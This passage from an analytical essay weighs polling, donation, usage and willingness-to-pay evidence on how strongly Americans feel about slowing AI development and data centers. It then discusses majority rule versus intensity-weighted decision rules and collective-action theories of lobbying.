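Some questions of the second type are not evidence about AI. According to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory*, voters in the CNN Voter Poll chose the nation's top issue from the economy, democracy, crime, foreign policy, healthcare and immigration, so they could not have chosen AI.

Neither type of question measures how many votes AI changed. Suppose a voter scores the Democratic candidate 6 points better on the cost of living and 2 points better on data centers, and the Republican 7 points better on immigration. She votes for the Democrat by 8 to 7. She would name immigration as her most important issue, but without the data center issue she would have voted Republican. However, a loyal Democrat who called data centers crucial would probably have voted Democratic anyway.

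In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, reported in Talking Points Memo, opponents of data centers were more likely to intend to vote for Democratic candidates, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. This doesn't prove that data centers changed votes, because Democratic candidates campaigned against them and some supporters may have adopted their candidates' view.

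Voters may also be unable to express a strong feeling through their vote because no candidate offers what they want. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll on the pace of AI, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Roughly half of the Democratic House voters in the CNN poll also thought neither party could handle AI better. *Reason* adds that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because candidates of both parties had turned against data centers and voters saw no difference between them.

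A Hart Research poll found a much clearer party advantage. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points, after neither party had an edge in August. This result deserves less weight than the AP-NORC figures because Climate Power, the advocacy group that released it, wants Democrats in Congress to regulate data centers.

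The 66-to-31 split among voters who called data centers crucial shows which party they chose, not what they wanted done. CBS News found that most self-identified Republicans opposed having a data center in their area, so many of the 31% were probably opponents too. Some supporters of data centers may also have called the issue crucial, but they can't have been a majority of the Democratic voters who did. Scripps News reports that 88% of Democratic House voters would oppose a data center in their community and that fewer than 3 in 10 called the issue crucial. If 28% did, at least 16% of Democratic House voters were opponents who called it crucial, because only 12% were not opponents. Opponents would then be at least 57% of those who called it crucial, and their real share is likely much higher.

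Voters outside the United States also seem to put AI low on their lists. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. A lot happened in AI between that survey and the 2026 elections, so its ranking may have risen.

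People can care about a policy even when it has low salience, meaning that it weighs little in their vote. Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, though they had other reasons for choosing a candidate.

### How strongly people feel

The clearest comparison of how strongly the two sides feel comes from the Pew survey that Hartig describes. Forty-three percent disliked "a lot" a political leader who supports building data centers in their area, while 3% liked such a leader a lot. The survey reached 3,917 registered voters between 28 September and 4 October (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). With a sample that large, chance can't explain a ratio of about 14 to 1.

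Much of this feeling may have little to do with AI. In the August survey in *Talking Points Memo*, 65% of respondents opposed data centers in their communities and explained why in their own words. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Thirteen percent, or a fifth of those opposed, expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. If the same fraction applied to Pew's 43%, about 9% of voters would strongly dislike pro-data-center leaders because of AI itself. That is still three times the 3% on the other side, some of whom probably care more about local jobs and taxes than about AI.

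Opinions about AI in general look quite different. The consultancy Narrative Strategies asked 1,033 registered voters whether they viewed AI favourably or unfavourably.

| View of AI | Very | Somewhat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 19% | 36% | 55% |
| Unfavourable | 15% | 21% | 37% |

More people are very favourable than very unfavourable, but critics are slightly more likely to hold their view strongly. About 41% of critics chose "very", compared with 35% of people with a favourable view, a gap small enough to be chance. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers, with 17% and 20% very favourable.

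This poll seems to conflict with the exit polls, in which most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, but it may have reached different people, and it asked a different question. Someone can like using a chatbot and still worry about its effect on society, just as a person can enjoy driving and want lower speed limits. If the two polls describe the same population, and 55% like AI while 64% think it is developing too fast, then at least 19% hold both views.

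Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that half of Americans are very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, slightly more than the 48% who are very concerned about people being unable to find jobs and well below the 74% for gas and energy prices. This question can't show which side cares more, because it measures concern but not enthusiasm, so a person who expects AI to double their income is counted only as unconcerned.

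The bigger problem is that verbal scales have a top category. In the first example, suppose a pollster treats any valuation of $75 or more as a strong opinion. The 64 people who would each pay $100 for a slowdown would all have strong opinions, as would the 8 who would each pay $1,000 to keep the present pace. The 28 who would pay $50 would have mild ones. The pollster would report that 64% strongly favour slowing down and 8% strongly favour the present pace, and readers would conclude that the cautious side cares more. The results would not show that each of the 8 would pay ten times as much as each person who wants a slowdown.

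The same pattern could underlie Pew's 43% and 3%. Those figures make it very unlikely that most people with strong feelings want more data centers, but they provide little information about the few with the strongest feelings, who affect the mean most. AP-NORC's question about the pace of AI records only which direction people favor, so we don't even know how many feel strongly.

The size of the group at the cautious extreme is uncertain too. The 22% of Americans who told YouGov that a superintelligence would kill everyone should value a slowdown more than almost anything they own, if they fully believe it and expect one soon. But about 1% of voters said AI drove their vote. Either the belief has little effect on what most of the 22% do, or they doubt any candidate would prevent the disaster. A pollster can't tell which by asking whether people agree with a statement.

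### Money and effort

Actions are harder to exaggerate than poll answers because they take money or effort. The largest figure here is for advertising. Climate Power's memo, citing the tracking firm AdImpact, reports that $311 million went to ads mentioning AI data centers in 137 races across 42 states. Democrats accounted for $234 million and Republicans for $71 million. This is evidence only of what campaigns expected voters to respond to, and the campaigns may have been wrong. *Reason* notes that operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* just before the election that attacks on data centers were working badly.

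Donations from individuals suggest that people who favor fast AI development feel more strongly. According to Mills, the political network Leading the Future said at its launch in August 2025 that it had about $100 million behind it. Its supporters include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and investors from Silicon Valley. Probably few people who want to slow AI down have given as much as its main backers.

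The $100 million is a poor measure of how much more the donors care. The 64% of American adults who think AI is developing too fast number roughly 170 million, so they could match the sum by giving about 60 cents each. They don't, partly because each gains almost nothing from their own 60 cents. An investor with a large share in an AI company may expect a favourable law to return more than the donation cost, and so has a reason to give even without strong feelings about AI.

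Wealth also distorts the comparison. A person with $10 billion who gives $10 million gives up a thousandth of their wealth, as does a person with $200,000 who gives $200. Measured by willingness to pay, the billionaire cares 50,000 times as much, even though the two care equally if we measure by the share of wealth they give up.

Time is more evenly distributed than money, and measuring how much people care by the time they spend favours the cautious side, at least in local disputes. Most of the people who voted for Harwood's ballot measure had already signed the petition for it, and residents of Ottawa sued their city to get a vote. Chambers of commerce and companies campaign for data centers, but their staff do it as part of their job.

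Local campaigns reveal little about the typical resident, and national efforts have had less effect. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction from AI have not led to mass mobilisation, and that very few people search for the topic online. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public engagement with AI risk, and so has no obvious motive to understate public concern.

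Extinction may be the largest possible loss, yet it motivates people least. The paper suggests this is because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. If so, people's effort understates what they have at stake. But most people may instead think extinction is very unlikely, in which case they are acting in line with their beliefs.

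Protests add little information about the average person on either side. Suppose attending one takes four hours, valued at $30 an hour, and raises the chance of a slowdown by 1 in 10,000. Someone who went only to bring about the slowdown would have to value it at $1.2 million or more. Most protesters must therefore have other motives, such as a sense of duty or the company of like-minded people. People who stay home might still value a slowdown at $50,000 each.

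Career choices could reveal much larger valuations. A researcher who leaves a $400,000 job at an AI company for a $150,000 job in safety research actually gives up $250,000 a year, though perhaps more to avoid taking part than to slow AI down, since the company can usually hire a replacement. A researcher who stays reveals much less, because the salary would keep many people in the job whether or not they wanted AI to go faster. It would be useful to compare how many people take a pay cut to speed AI up with how many take one to slow it down, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

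### What it would take for users to give up AI

Everyone who uses AI gets some value from it, including people who never donate or protest. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) estimated this value by finding how much users would have to be paid to give up generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) for a month. The average was $98, which comes to roughly $97 billion a year for about 82 million American users.

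This is a measure of willingness to accept, because it treats users as entitled to the product. It is the right one for a policy that would take AI away from people who already have it. The economists' approach also captures value that sales figures miss, since many people use the free versions.

The value of generative AI is spread unevenly. At the time of the estimate, its 82 million users were fewer than a third of American adults, so the median adult would have needed no payment to give it up. The mean over all adults, including non-users, was about $30 a month. Use has grown since then, and the median may now be above zero.

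An average of $98 among users could mean that everyone needs $98, or that nine in ten need $20 and the rest need $800 each. The second pattern resembles the 8 people in the first example, and it seems closer to the truth, because some people use AI all day for work and others ask it for a recipe once a week. OpenAI has sold ChatGPT subscriptions at both $20 and $200 a month, and some customers have chosen the $200 plan.

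The use of AI is evidence that a minority would lose a lot if AI disappeared, but a slowdown would leave them with the tools they already have. Someone who would have to be paid $98 to go without AI for a month would need about $1,176 for a year. If next year's tools would be worth $20 a month more to them than this year's, a one-year delay in new releases would cost them about $240, while it would cost nothing to someone satisfied with the present version.

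The value each new release adds therefore matters much more than the total value. For most users, a slightly better chatbot may be worth a dollar or two a month. For a programmer whose work gets much faster, or a patient hoping for a new drug, the next few years of progress could be worth more than all the progress so far. An estimate of how much people would have to be paid to give up today's products doesn't measure the value of further progress.

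People who use AI also don't necessarily support developing it faster. A translator might have to be paid $300 to go without AI for a month while her competitors keep using it, yet prefer that nobody had it, because then she could charge her old rates. Adding up the value people get from using AI would count her $300 in favor of faster development, even though she opposes it.

The value people put on using AI may partly reflect how much money they have. Trippenbach and colleagues found that optimism about AI was concentrated among men and better-off people, while women and people on lower incomes were more worried.

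### What people would pay to slow AI down

No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample what they would pay to slow AI down or to keep it at its present pace. Jones's figure of $100,000 for avoiding a 1% risk of death is based on the value government agencies put on a life, not on a survey about AI.

In local votes on data centers, people come closest to facing a real price. CBS News polling earlier in 2026 found that more people thought data centers would help local tax revenue than hurt it, so many residents who opposed them probably knew they were giving up some money. But they may also have expected to save on electricity.

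A study could fill the gap with a method that economists already use to value clean air or wildlife. Researchers would describe a specific policy, such as a one-year delay to systems more powerful than today's, and say whether China would join. Each respondent would vote for or against it as if in a referendum, at a stated yearly cost to their household in taxes or higher prices. The cost would vary at random between respondents, so nobody would have to come up with a valuation of their own. For example, the results might look like this:

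| Yearly cost | Share voting for the delay |
|---|---|
| $25 | 50% |
| $100 | 40% |
| $500 | 20% |
| $2,000 | 5% |

The median willingness to pay is the cost at which support falls to half, which is $25 here. The mean depends on the whole table. If $S(b)$ is the share who would pay at least $b$, and the costs from lowest to highest are $b_1$ to $b_4$, the mean is at least

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} b_j\,[S(b_j) - S(b_{j+1})]$$

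with $S(b_5)$ set to zero. This counts each person at the highest cost that they are sure to accept:

$$10\% \times 25 + 20\% \times 100 + 15\% \times 500 + 5\% \times 2000 = \$197.50$$

The mean is about eight times the median, and the 5% who would pay $2,000 contribute half of the mean. If the researchers had stopped at $500, the mean would have been $122.50. Without questions about high costs, a survey can't detect the people whose valuations could outweigh the majority's.

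Respondents who prefer the present pace would need the reverse question, in which the delay will happen unless they pay to prevent it. Otherwise the study would record their willingness to pay for the delay as zero when it is negative. Asking a separate group how much they would have to be paid to accept the outcome they oppose would show how much the answer depends on who holds the right to decide.

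Finding the extreme valuations would take a large sample. In an ordinary survey of 2,000 people, a group as common as the 8 in the first example would have 160 members, or 40 for each of the four costs, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points. A better design would recruit extra AI workers, shareholders, people with serious illnesses and people whose jobs AI might replace, then weight each group back to its share of the population.

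People tend to overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands, so the answers would probably be too high on both sides. The researchers could reduce this bias by telling respondents truthfully that legislators will see the results, and by counting only those who say they are certain they would pay. They should also test whether the answers change with the size of the benefit. One group might consider a delay that cuts the risk of disaster by one percentage point, and another a delay that cuts it by five. If both groups would pay the same amount, they are probably expressing a general attitude to AI rather than how much they value the policy.

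The survey would also need to ask how likely people think a disaster is, to separate differences in belief from differences in what people care about.

### Which way the skew runs

On the evidence so far, supporters of faster AI care more than the other side by some measures but not by others.

| Measure | Side that looks more intense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Probably opponents of data centers | Doesn't ask about pace, and many see no difference between the parties |
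| Strong opinions about data centers | Opponents, by 43% to 3% | Can't distinguish a valuation of $100 from one of $1,000 |
| Strong opinions about AI itself | Too close to call | Liking AI is compatible with wanting it slower |
| Political donations | Supporters of faster AI | Reflects wealth and expected profit |
| Voluntary effort | Opponents, in local disputes | Active people may not be typical |
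| Use of AI | A minority of heavy users | Values having AI, not getting better AI sooner |
| Willingness to pay for a slower or faster pace | Unknown | No survey |

Opponents of fast development lead on measures that count people, but supporters lead on the measure that counts dollars. We would expect this result if a large group had fairly strong feelings and a small group had a great deal of money at stake, as in the first example, or if the small group were richer.

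The measures don't show whether some people on the cautious side would also pay extreme amounts, and the total is very sensitive to this. If only 4 of the 64 who want a slowdown would pay $1,000 instead of $100, their side's total rises to $10,000. That is more than the $9,400 the other 36 would pay, so the total would agree with the vote.

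## Adding up the stakes and judging the gap

Nobody has measured what Americans would pay for a slower or faster pace, so the real totals are unknown. An analyst can still use poll head counts to work out how many times larger the minority's average stake would have to be than the majority's for the two sides' totals to be equal. This multiple is the break-even ratio. If the actual ratio is clearly higher, total willingness to pay favors the minority's position, and if it is clearly lower, it favors the majority's. Near the break-even ratio, the answer depends on the unit of measurement and on a few extreme valuations, so the analyst has to test both before drawing a conclusion.

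### Break-even ratios from the polls

Let $M$, $K$ and $F$ be the shares of people who think AI is developing too fast, at about the right pace and too slowly. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the average amounts that people in each group have at stake in a choice between a slowdown and the present pace. People who want more speed presumably like a slowdown even less than people who are content, so both groups are on the same side. The totals are equal when

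$$M a = K b + F c$$

Dividing by $a$ gives the multiple that the people who want more speed would need:

$$\frac{c}{a} = \frac{M - K(b/a)}{F}$$

In the first example, the 28 cared half as much as the 64, so the 8 needed stakes (64 − 14)/8 = 6.25 times as large as those of the 64, which matches the $625 found earlier. The 8 had ten times as much at stake as the 64.

The Los Angeles Times reported the AP-NORC shares as 64%, 27% and 8%. If the 27% side with the 8% and care as much on average as the 64%, the 8% need an average stake 4.6 times the majority's to break even. If the 27% are indifferent, the multiple is 8. Labow gives the middle group as a quarter, which raises 4.6 to 4.9. The table repeats these calculations for the other polls, counting people who were not sure as having nothing at stake. Its last column is the break-even ratio for the whole minority, $M/(K+F)$.

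| Poll | Too fast, about right, too slow | Multiple if the middle group cares as much as the majority | Multiple if the middle group is indifferent | Ratio for the whole minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | 64, 27, 8 | 4.6 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63, 19, 2 | 22 | 31.5 | 3.0 |
| YouGov, early May | 71, 27, 2 | 22 | 35.5 | 2.4 |
| YouGov, three weeks later | 65, 22, 1 | 43 | 65 | 2.8 |

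The multiples for people who want faster AI development range from 4.6 to 65 because the calculation divides by a very small share. The 1% in the last row could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5% before rounding, so the multiple of 65 could be anything from 43 to 130.

The ratio for the whole minority is a better test because it varies much less and doesn't require knowing who has the large stakes. An investor with a fortune in AI shares might well tell a pollster that the pace is about right. In the first example, the 36 would pay $261 each on average, 2.6 times the average for the 64. That ratio is enough to reverse the result with AP-NORC's head counts but not with Pew's.

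A ratio of two or three is easy to reach if the majority has little at stake. If each person who wants a slowdown would pay $100, the others would have to average $180 to $300 to match the total. But if the majority believes a slowdown would remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, which is worth about $10,000 at the value US agencies put on a life, the others would have to average $18,000 to $30,000. Some shareholders and patients waiting for a cure would have that much at stake, but the average has to hold across 21% to 35% of adults, most of whom think the pace is about right. The size of the risk the majority sees therefore matters more than which poll is correct.

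### How much each person's dollar should count

An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so a total in dollars gives the rich more influence than their welfare justifies. Economists can correct for this with welfare weights, which multiply each person's dollars by how much an extra dollar is worth to them. If the 8 have ten times the income of everyone else, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, each of their dollars counts as much as 10 cents from anyone else.

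| Group | Total in dollars | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 64, for slowing down | $6,400 | 1 | $6,400 |
| The 28, for the present pace | $1,400 | 1 | $1,400 |
| The 8, for the present pace | $8,000 | 0.1 | $800 |

The present pace now has $2,200 of support against $6,400, so the weighted total agrees with the vote.

A much smaller income gap would be enough, because the weighted total favours slowing down whenever the 8 earn more than 1.6 times as much as the others. Their $8,000 then counts for less than $5,000. If a dollar's worth is inversely proportional to the square of income, as it is when Jones's $\gamma$ is 2, an income ratio above about 1.26 is enough.

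Choosing weights means deciding how much one person's gain counts against another's, and Bergstrom doubts that reasonable people would agree on this in a society with diverse views. He quotes the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who complained in 1896 that the theory of public finance still rested on "the outdated political philosophy of absolutism", as though a benevolent ruler were ranking everyone's wants. But adding up unweighted dollars also applies weights, all equal to 1, which amounts to judging that $1,000 matters as much to a millionaire as to a cleaner.

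Many economists would still add up plain dollars and leave inequality to the tax system, since the policy with the larger dollar total leaves more to redistribute. That defence works only if someone redistributes the gains. Bergstrom also mentions a more modest use for weights, proposed by Paul Samuelson in 1947, in which economists work out what follows from different value judgements without endorsing any of them. An analyst can do this by reporting the threshold of 1.6 and letting readers decide whether the 8 are that much richer and whether it should matter.

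People's wealth also limits how much they can offer for caution. Suppose the 64 were certain that the present pace would kill them, and each owned $50,000. Together they could offer at most $3.2 million, so a single investor who stood to lose $4 million from a slowdown could outbid them. Poorer Americans are also somewhat more worried about some of AI's effects. In YouGov's early May poll, 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on, compared with 47% of people with higher incomes. Asking how much compensation people would accept, instead of how much they would pay, removes the limit but can give a veto to anyone who refuses every offer.

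Giving everyone the same number of points also keeps wealth out of the measure. Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, asked 647 Californians to divide 100 points among four ballot propositions by how important each was to them. They simulated thousands of electorates from each half of the sample and scored majority voting on a scale where 0% means deciding at random and 100% means the side with more points always wins. Majority voting scored 71% in one half and 94% in the other.

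Where majority voting fell short, the vote was very close. In one half of the sample, opponents of a proposal to make police check immigration status won 129 to 125, although its supporters gave it more points in total. The break-even ratio was only 1.03, so a slight difference in intensity was enough to reverse the result. The lowest ratio for the pace of AI is 1.8, so a reversal there would take a much larger difference.

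Points also limit how much a small group can count. In YouGov's early May poll, if the 2% who wanted more speed gave all their points to AI and the 27% who were content gave it none, the 71% would need to give it only 3 points each to have the larger total. The drawback is that everyone gets 100 points regardless of how much their life could change, so someone with a fatal illness gets no more than someone who finds politics mildly interesting.

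### When one person decides the total

Suppose the 8 value the present pace at $500 each, so that the total favours slowing down by $1,000. If just one of them would pay $1,600 instead, the total favours the present pace. Even in a city of a million people with the same proportions, where the total would favour slowing down by $10 million, one investor who stood to lose $11 million could reverse the result.

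A survey would usually miss such people. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 would pay $1 million for the present pace, which adds $100 to the true mean. A random sample of 2,000 people has an 82% chance of including none of them, in which case they would add nothing to the estimated mean. Each one included would add $500, so the estimate of their contribution could never be the correct $100.

One response is trimming, which means dropping the same number of valuations from each end before taking the mean. This is what trimming does to the first example:

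| People dropped from each end | Mean valuation of the rest |
|---|---|
| 0 | +$30 |
| 1 | +$21 |
| 3 | +$3 |
| 4 | −$7 |
| 8 | −$50 |
| 49 | −$100 |

Dropping nobody gives the ordinary mean, while dropping 49 people from each end leaves only the middle two and gives the median. Trimming more people therefore moves the result gradually from the total to the majority vote, and whoever decides how many to trim is deciding how far to follow the majority.

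It would be better to check the extreme answers in a survey than to trim them. The highest answers are likely to include typing errors, protests and boasts, but some will be true, and the main reason for adding up stakes is to notice when a few people stand to lose a great deal. Checking could also introduce bias, because an investor can document a shareholding, but a person who would give half their savings to reduce the risk of extinction can't document that. Keeping only the documented extreme answers would bias the total towards faster development.

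Anyone who reports a total for the pace of AI should therefore also report how much trimming, and how large an income gap, would reverse it. In the first example, the total of $3,000 in favour of the present pace is fragile, because dropping four people from each end would reverse it, and so would an income gap of 1.6.

### Whether intensity should count at all

Some defenders of majority rule would reject the whole calculation because they think a democracy should count people, not how strongly they feel. The political scientist Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) made strength of preference a central problem of democratic theory, and considered a bare majority that slightly prefers one option and a large minority that strongly prefers the other. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, quote his view that "probably no one would advocate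 the Rule [majority rule] for every situation".

According to Casella and Sanchez, Dahl thought an intense minority should prevail only if its preferences really are intense and the majority really is indifferent. He concluded that no realistic rule could ensure this, partly because intensity is hard to observe, though he also thought that "we must guess intelligently about such things".

The pace of AI doesn't seem to meet Dahl's condition of an indifferent majority. In Pew's survey of registered voters, far more people strongly disliked leaders who support local data centers than strongly liked them. The question was about data centers rather than the pace of AI, but the result is hard to reconcile with an indifferent majority. Someone who accepts Dahl's exception would need much better evidence to apply it here.

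Morgan, a philosopher, accused Dahl of refusing to engage with ethical issues, and Kendall and Carey objected that he had defended the exception on grounds of stability instead of ethics. Stability is a poor guide to the pace of AI, because judging by stability favors whichever side can cause more trouble, whether by moving laboratories abroad or by blocking building sites.

Kendall and Carey illustrate the problem with two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four have mild preferences, but Mr Smith is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat. Letting him have his way looks fair and sensible, but Kendall and Carey deny that a preference should win just because it is intense. In their account of American politics, people who want change and people who resist it must both plead their case to a kind of jury of people the issue doesn't affect. On the pace of AI, that jury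 might include the 16% of Pew's respondents who were not sure.

#### Equal votes or votes in proportion to stakes

The simplest argument for majority rule is political equality. Adding up dollars gives each of the 8 as much influence as ten of the 64, while a vote gives everyone equal influence. Kendall and Carey cite the political theorist Henry Mayo, who conceded that it would offend common sense and fair play for a lukewarm majority of just over half to overrule a passionate minority of just under half. But he called the case artificial and thought it would not arise, except possibly where a minority was alienated or permanent. Kendall and Carey complain that he offered no other justification.

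Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that majority rule can itself violate political equality when there are permanent minorities, because their members don't have equal power. The people who want faster AI are probably not a permanent minority. They come from both parties, so many of them will be on the winning side of other votes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer a more direct challenge in *Democracy and Proportionality*, where they argue that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. They argue that this respects people more than equal votes do, because equal votes can put those with a lot to lose under the control of those who are barely affected. Proportional power also explains why a town decides its local matters without asking the whole country.

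They support the principle with a theorem about weighted voting. For each pair of options $x$ and $y$, person $i$'s vote has the weight

$$w_i = |f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|$$

Here $I_i(x)$ measures how well person $i$'s interests fare under option $x$, and $f$ rises more and more slowly, so the same gain counts for more if the person is badly off. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the larger sum of $f(I_i)$ always wins, because each side's weights add up to its total gain in $f$ from winning. Options can be ranked by these sums, so weighted votes can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

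Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that an official who could measure everyone's stakes would still need a vote to find the best option, because stakes show how much a decision matters to people but not which option they prefer. An official might know that the pace of AI matters a great deal to radiologists without knowing whether they want it faster or slower.

The theorem holds for any measure of interests. Among the hundred people, the present pace wins by 9,400 to 6,400 when the weights are in plain dollars, and the slowdown wins by 6,400 to 2,200 when they are adjusted for income. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by human flourishing rather than money, and they say that strong feelings alone do not justify extra power. By their measure, a wealthy investor who would hardly notice losing $1,000 has a small stake, and a translator who would lose her profession has a large one.

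If the main danger is extinction, nearly everyone's life is at stake, and the principle leads back to roughly equal votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes in general elections for the same reason. The case for unequal votes on the pace of AI is stronger if AI mainly affects jobs and medicine, where some people have far more at stake than others. People who favour weighted votes disagree about the weights, and Angell and Huseby argue in *The All Affected Principle* that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version of the principle faces serious objections.

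Ordinary elections already give some weight to how strongly people feel, because people who care little often don't vote. If all 36 voted, they would win if fewer than 56% of the 64 did.

#### Consent and the number of lives

Supporters of a slowdown can argue, without adding up the stakes, that nobody may expose others to a deadly risk without their consent. On this view, the 36 can accept the danger for themselves but not for the 64, and the same would hold if only 6 people objected.

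Taken literally, the principle would forbid driving, because driving puts pedestrians at risk. Most people who hold it make exceptions for risks that are tiny, or that people impose on one another and all benefit from. An American's chance of dying on the road is roughly 1 in 8,000 a year. A 1% risk of extinction is 80 times as large, and a few companies would be imposing it on everyone, so the exception for driving doesn't clearly cover it. But someone who puts the risk from AI below 0.01% could consider it no worse than the risk of dying on the road in a given year.

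Supporters of the principle must also decide whose consent is required. If every individual has to agree, one person can block any new system. If a majority can agree for everyone, the principle turns into majority rule, and the polls suggest the majority has not agreed.

Utilitarians reply that a vote doesn't measure how much each person loses. *Voting Squared* gives the example of a town deciding whether to build a park. Elderly people and families with young children would benefit greatly, but a bare majority would slightly prefer not to spend the money, so the park isn't built, even if the minority would gain more than the majority saves.

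The pace of AI development could affect how many people die. Suppose a year's slowdown would cut the risk that AI kills all hundred people by 0.1 percentage points, which prevents 0.1 deaths on average. Suppose also that the 8 are seriously ill, and that waiting another year for a new treatment would give each of them an extra 5% chance of dying. The slowdown would cause 0.4 deaths on average, four times as many as it prevents, but would still win by 64 to 36. It would save lives overall only if it cut the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points. Counting lives also avoids the problem of unequal wealth, since a poor person's life counts as much as a rich person's.

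Someone who accepts the consent principle can reply that the two kinds of death are not equivalent, because a company that releases a dangerous system imposes a risk, whereas a slowdown only fails to save people from illness. If imposing a death were five times as bad as failing to prevent one, the slowdown would be justified once it cut the risk by 0.08 points, so the 0.1-point cut in the example would be enough.

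## Concentrated gains, spread-out risks and who wins in politics

Government policy on the pace of AI may match neither the majority's choice nor the option with the larger total willingness to pay. In the version of the example where each of the 8 people with strong preferences would pay only $500 to keep the present pace, the vote and the total both favour slowing down. The 8 might still get their way, because each has five times as much reason as any of the 64 to lobby, donate or hire a lawyer.

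### Why small groups organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson explained the advantage of small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a policy, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to win it. Each member therefore compares the cost of helping with their own gain, not the group's. If a contribution of $c$ dollars raises the chance of success by $p$, someone with a stake of $s$ dollars gains from contributing only if

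$$p \times s > c$$

Suppose each dollar given raises a side's chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point. One of the 8, with a stake of $500, gains $1.25 on average for each dollar they give. One of the 64, with a stake of $100, gains 25 cents. If the 64 could act as one person, each dollar would bring them $16, but each of them decides alone. More supporters wouldn't help. If 6,400 people would each pay $100 to slow AI down, each would still gain only 25 cents per dollar.

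In a group of 8, people also notice when someone doesn't pay. Olson thought large groups organise mainly when they can force people to join, as some trade unions could, or when they offer members something outsiders can't get, such as insurance. He also described groups in which one member has so much at stake that that member will pay for everyone.

Large groups sometimes do better than Olson's argument implies. Millions of people vote, although one vote almost never decides an election. The US Congress passed strict air pollution limits in 1970 over the objections of car makers. Large groups can succeed partly because some political acts take little effort. Signing a petition takes a minute, so a large group whose members have modest stakes can collect many signatures even if it can't raise much money.

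### Who gains and who pays

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies into four types by whether few or many people benefit and whether few or many bear the burden. The AI examples in this table are not his.

| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Many | Client politics | Cancelling state AI laws that protect consumers |
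| Many | Few | Entrepreneurial politics | Mandatory safety tests, or a slowdown |
| Few | Few | Interest-group politics | A data center that one town must live beside |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Safety research that taxpayers fund |

In client politics, the few who gain usually win quietly because nobody else has much reason to pay attention. A slowdown is harder to pass because its opponents are organised and its supporters are not. Wilson thought such policies pass when a political entrepreneur, such as a legislator or campaigner, makes the public care about them, often after a scandal. His best-known example was Ralph Nader, who campaigned for safer cars in the 1960s. The state legislators who wrote AI laws in New York, California and Colorado have played a similar role.

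The categories depend on what people believe about the gains and costs. If voters think that AI rules would raise everyone's prices, a slowdown becomes a case of majoritarian politics. Trade groups have a reason to encourage that belief. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, or roughly $1,800 per American. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), most of that would be tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

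### When lobbying measures how much people care

Gary Becker took a more favourable view of lobbying in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983). In his model, each group spends money and effort on influence until another dollar would bring in less than a dollar. A group with more to lose spends more, so lobbying reflects the strength of preferences, which a vote does not measure. Wasteful policies also provoke more resistance, because they cost the losers more than they bring the winners. If rival groups are equally good at organising, the policy with the larger total willingness to pay behind it therefore tends to win.

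A simpler model by the economist Gordon Tullock shows how much depends on that condition. Two sides with stakes of $V$ and $W$ spend $x$ and $y$, and each side's chance of winning is its share of all the spending. The first side chooses $x$ to make its expected gain, $Vx/(x+y) - x$, as large as possible, and the second side does the same with $y$. This gives two conditions:

$$\frac{V y}{(x+y)^2} = 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{W x}{(x+y)^2} = 1$$

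Dividing one by the other gives $x/y = V/W$, so the first side wins with probability $V/(V+W)$. The side with the larger stake is more likely to win, as Becker argued.

That assumes each side acts as one person. If everyone decides alone, only the people with the largest individual stake on each side have a reason to give, so $V$ and $W$ are those individual stakes rather than each side's total. This table gives the chance that the hundred people keep the present pace.

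| | Each of the 8 has $1,000 at stake | Each of the 8 has $500 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Option with the larger total | Present pace | Slowing down |
| Both sides act as one | 59% | 46% |
| Everyone decides alone | 91% | 83% |
| The 8 act as one, everyone else alone | 99% | 98% |

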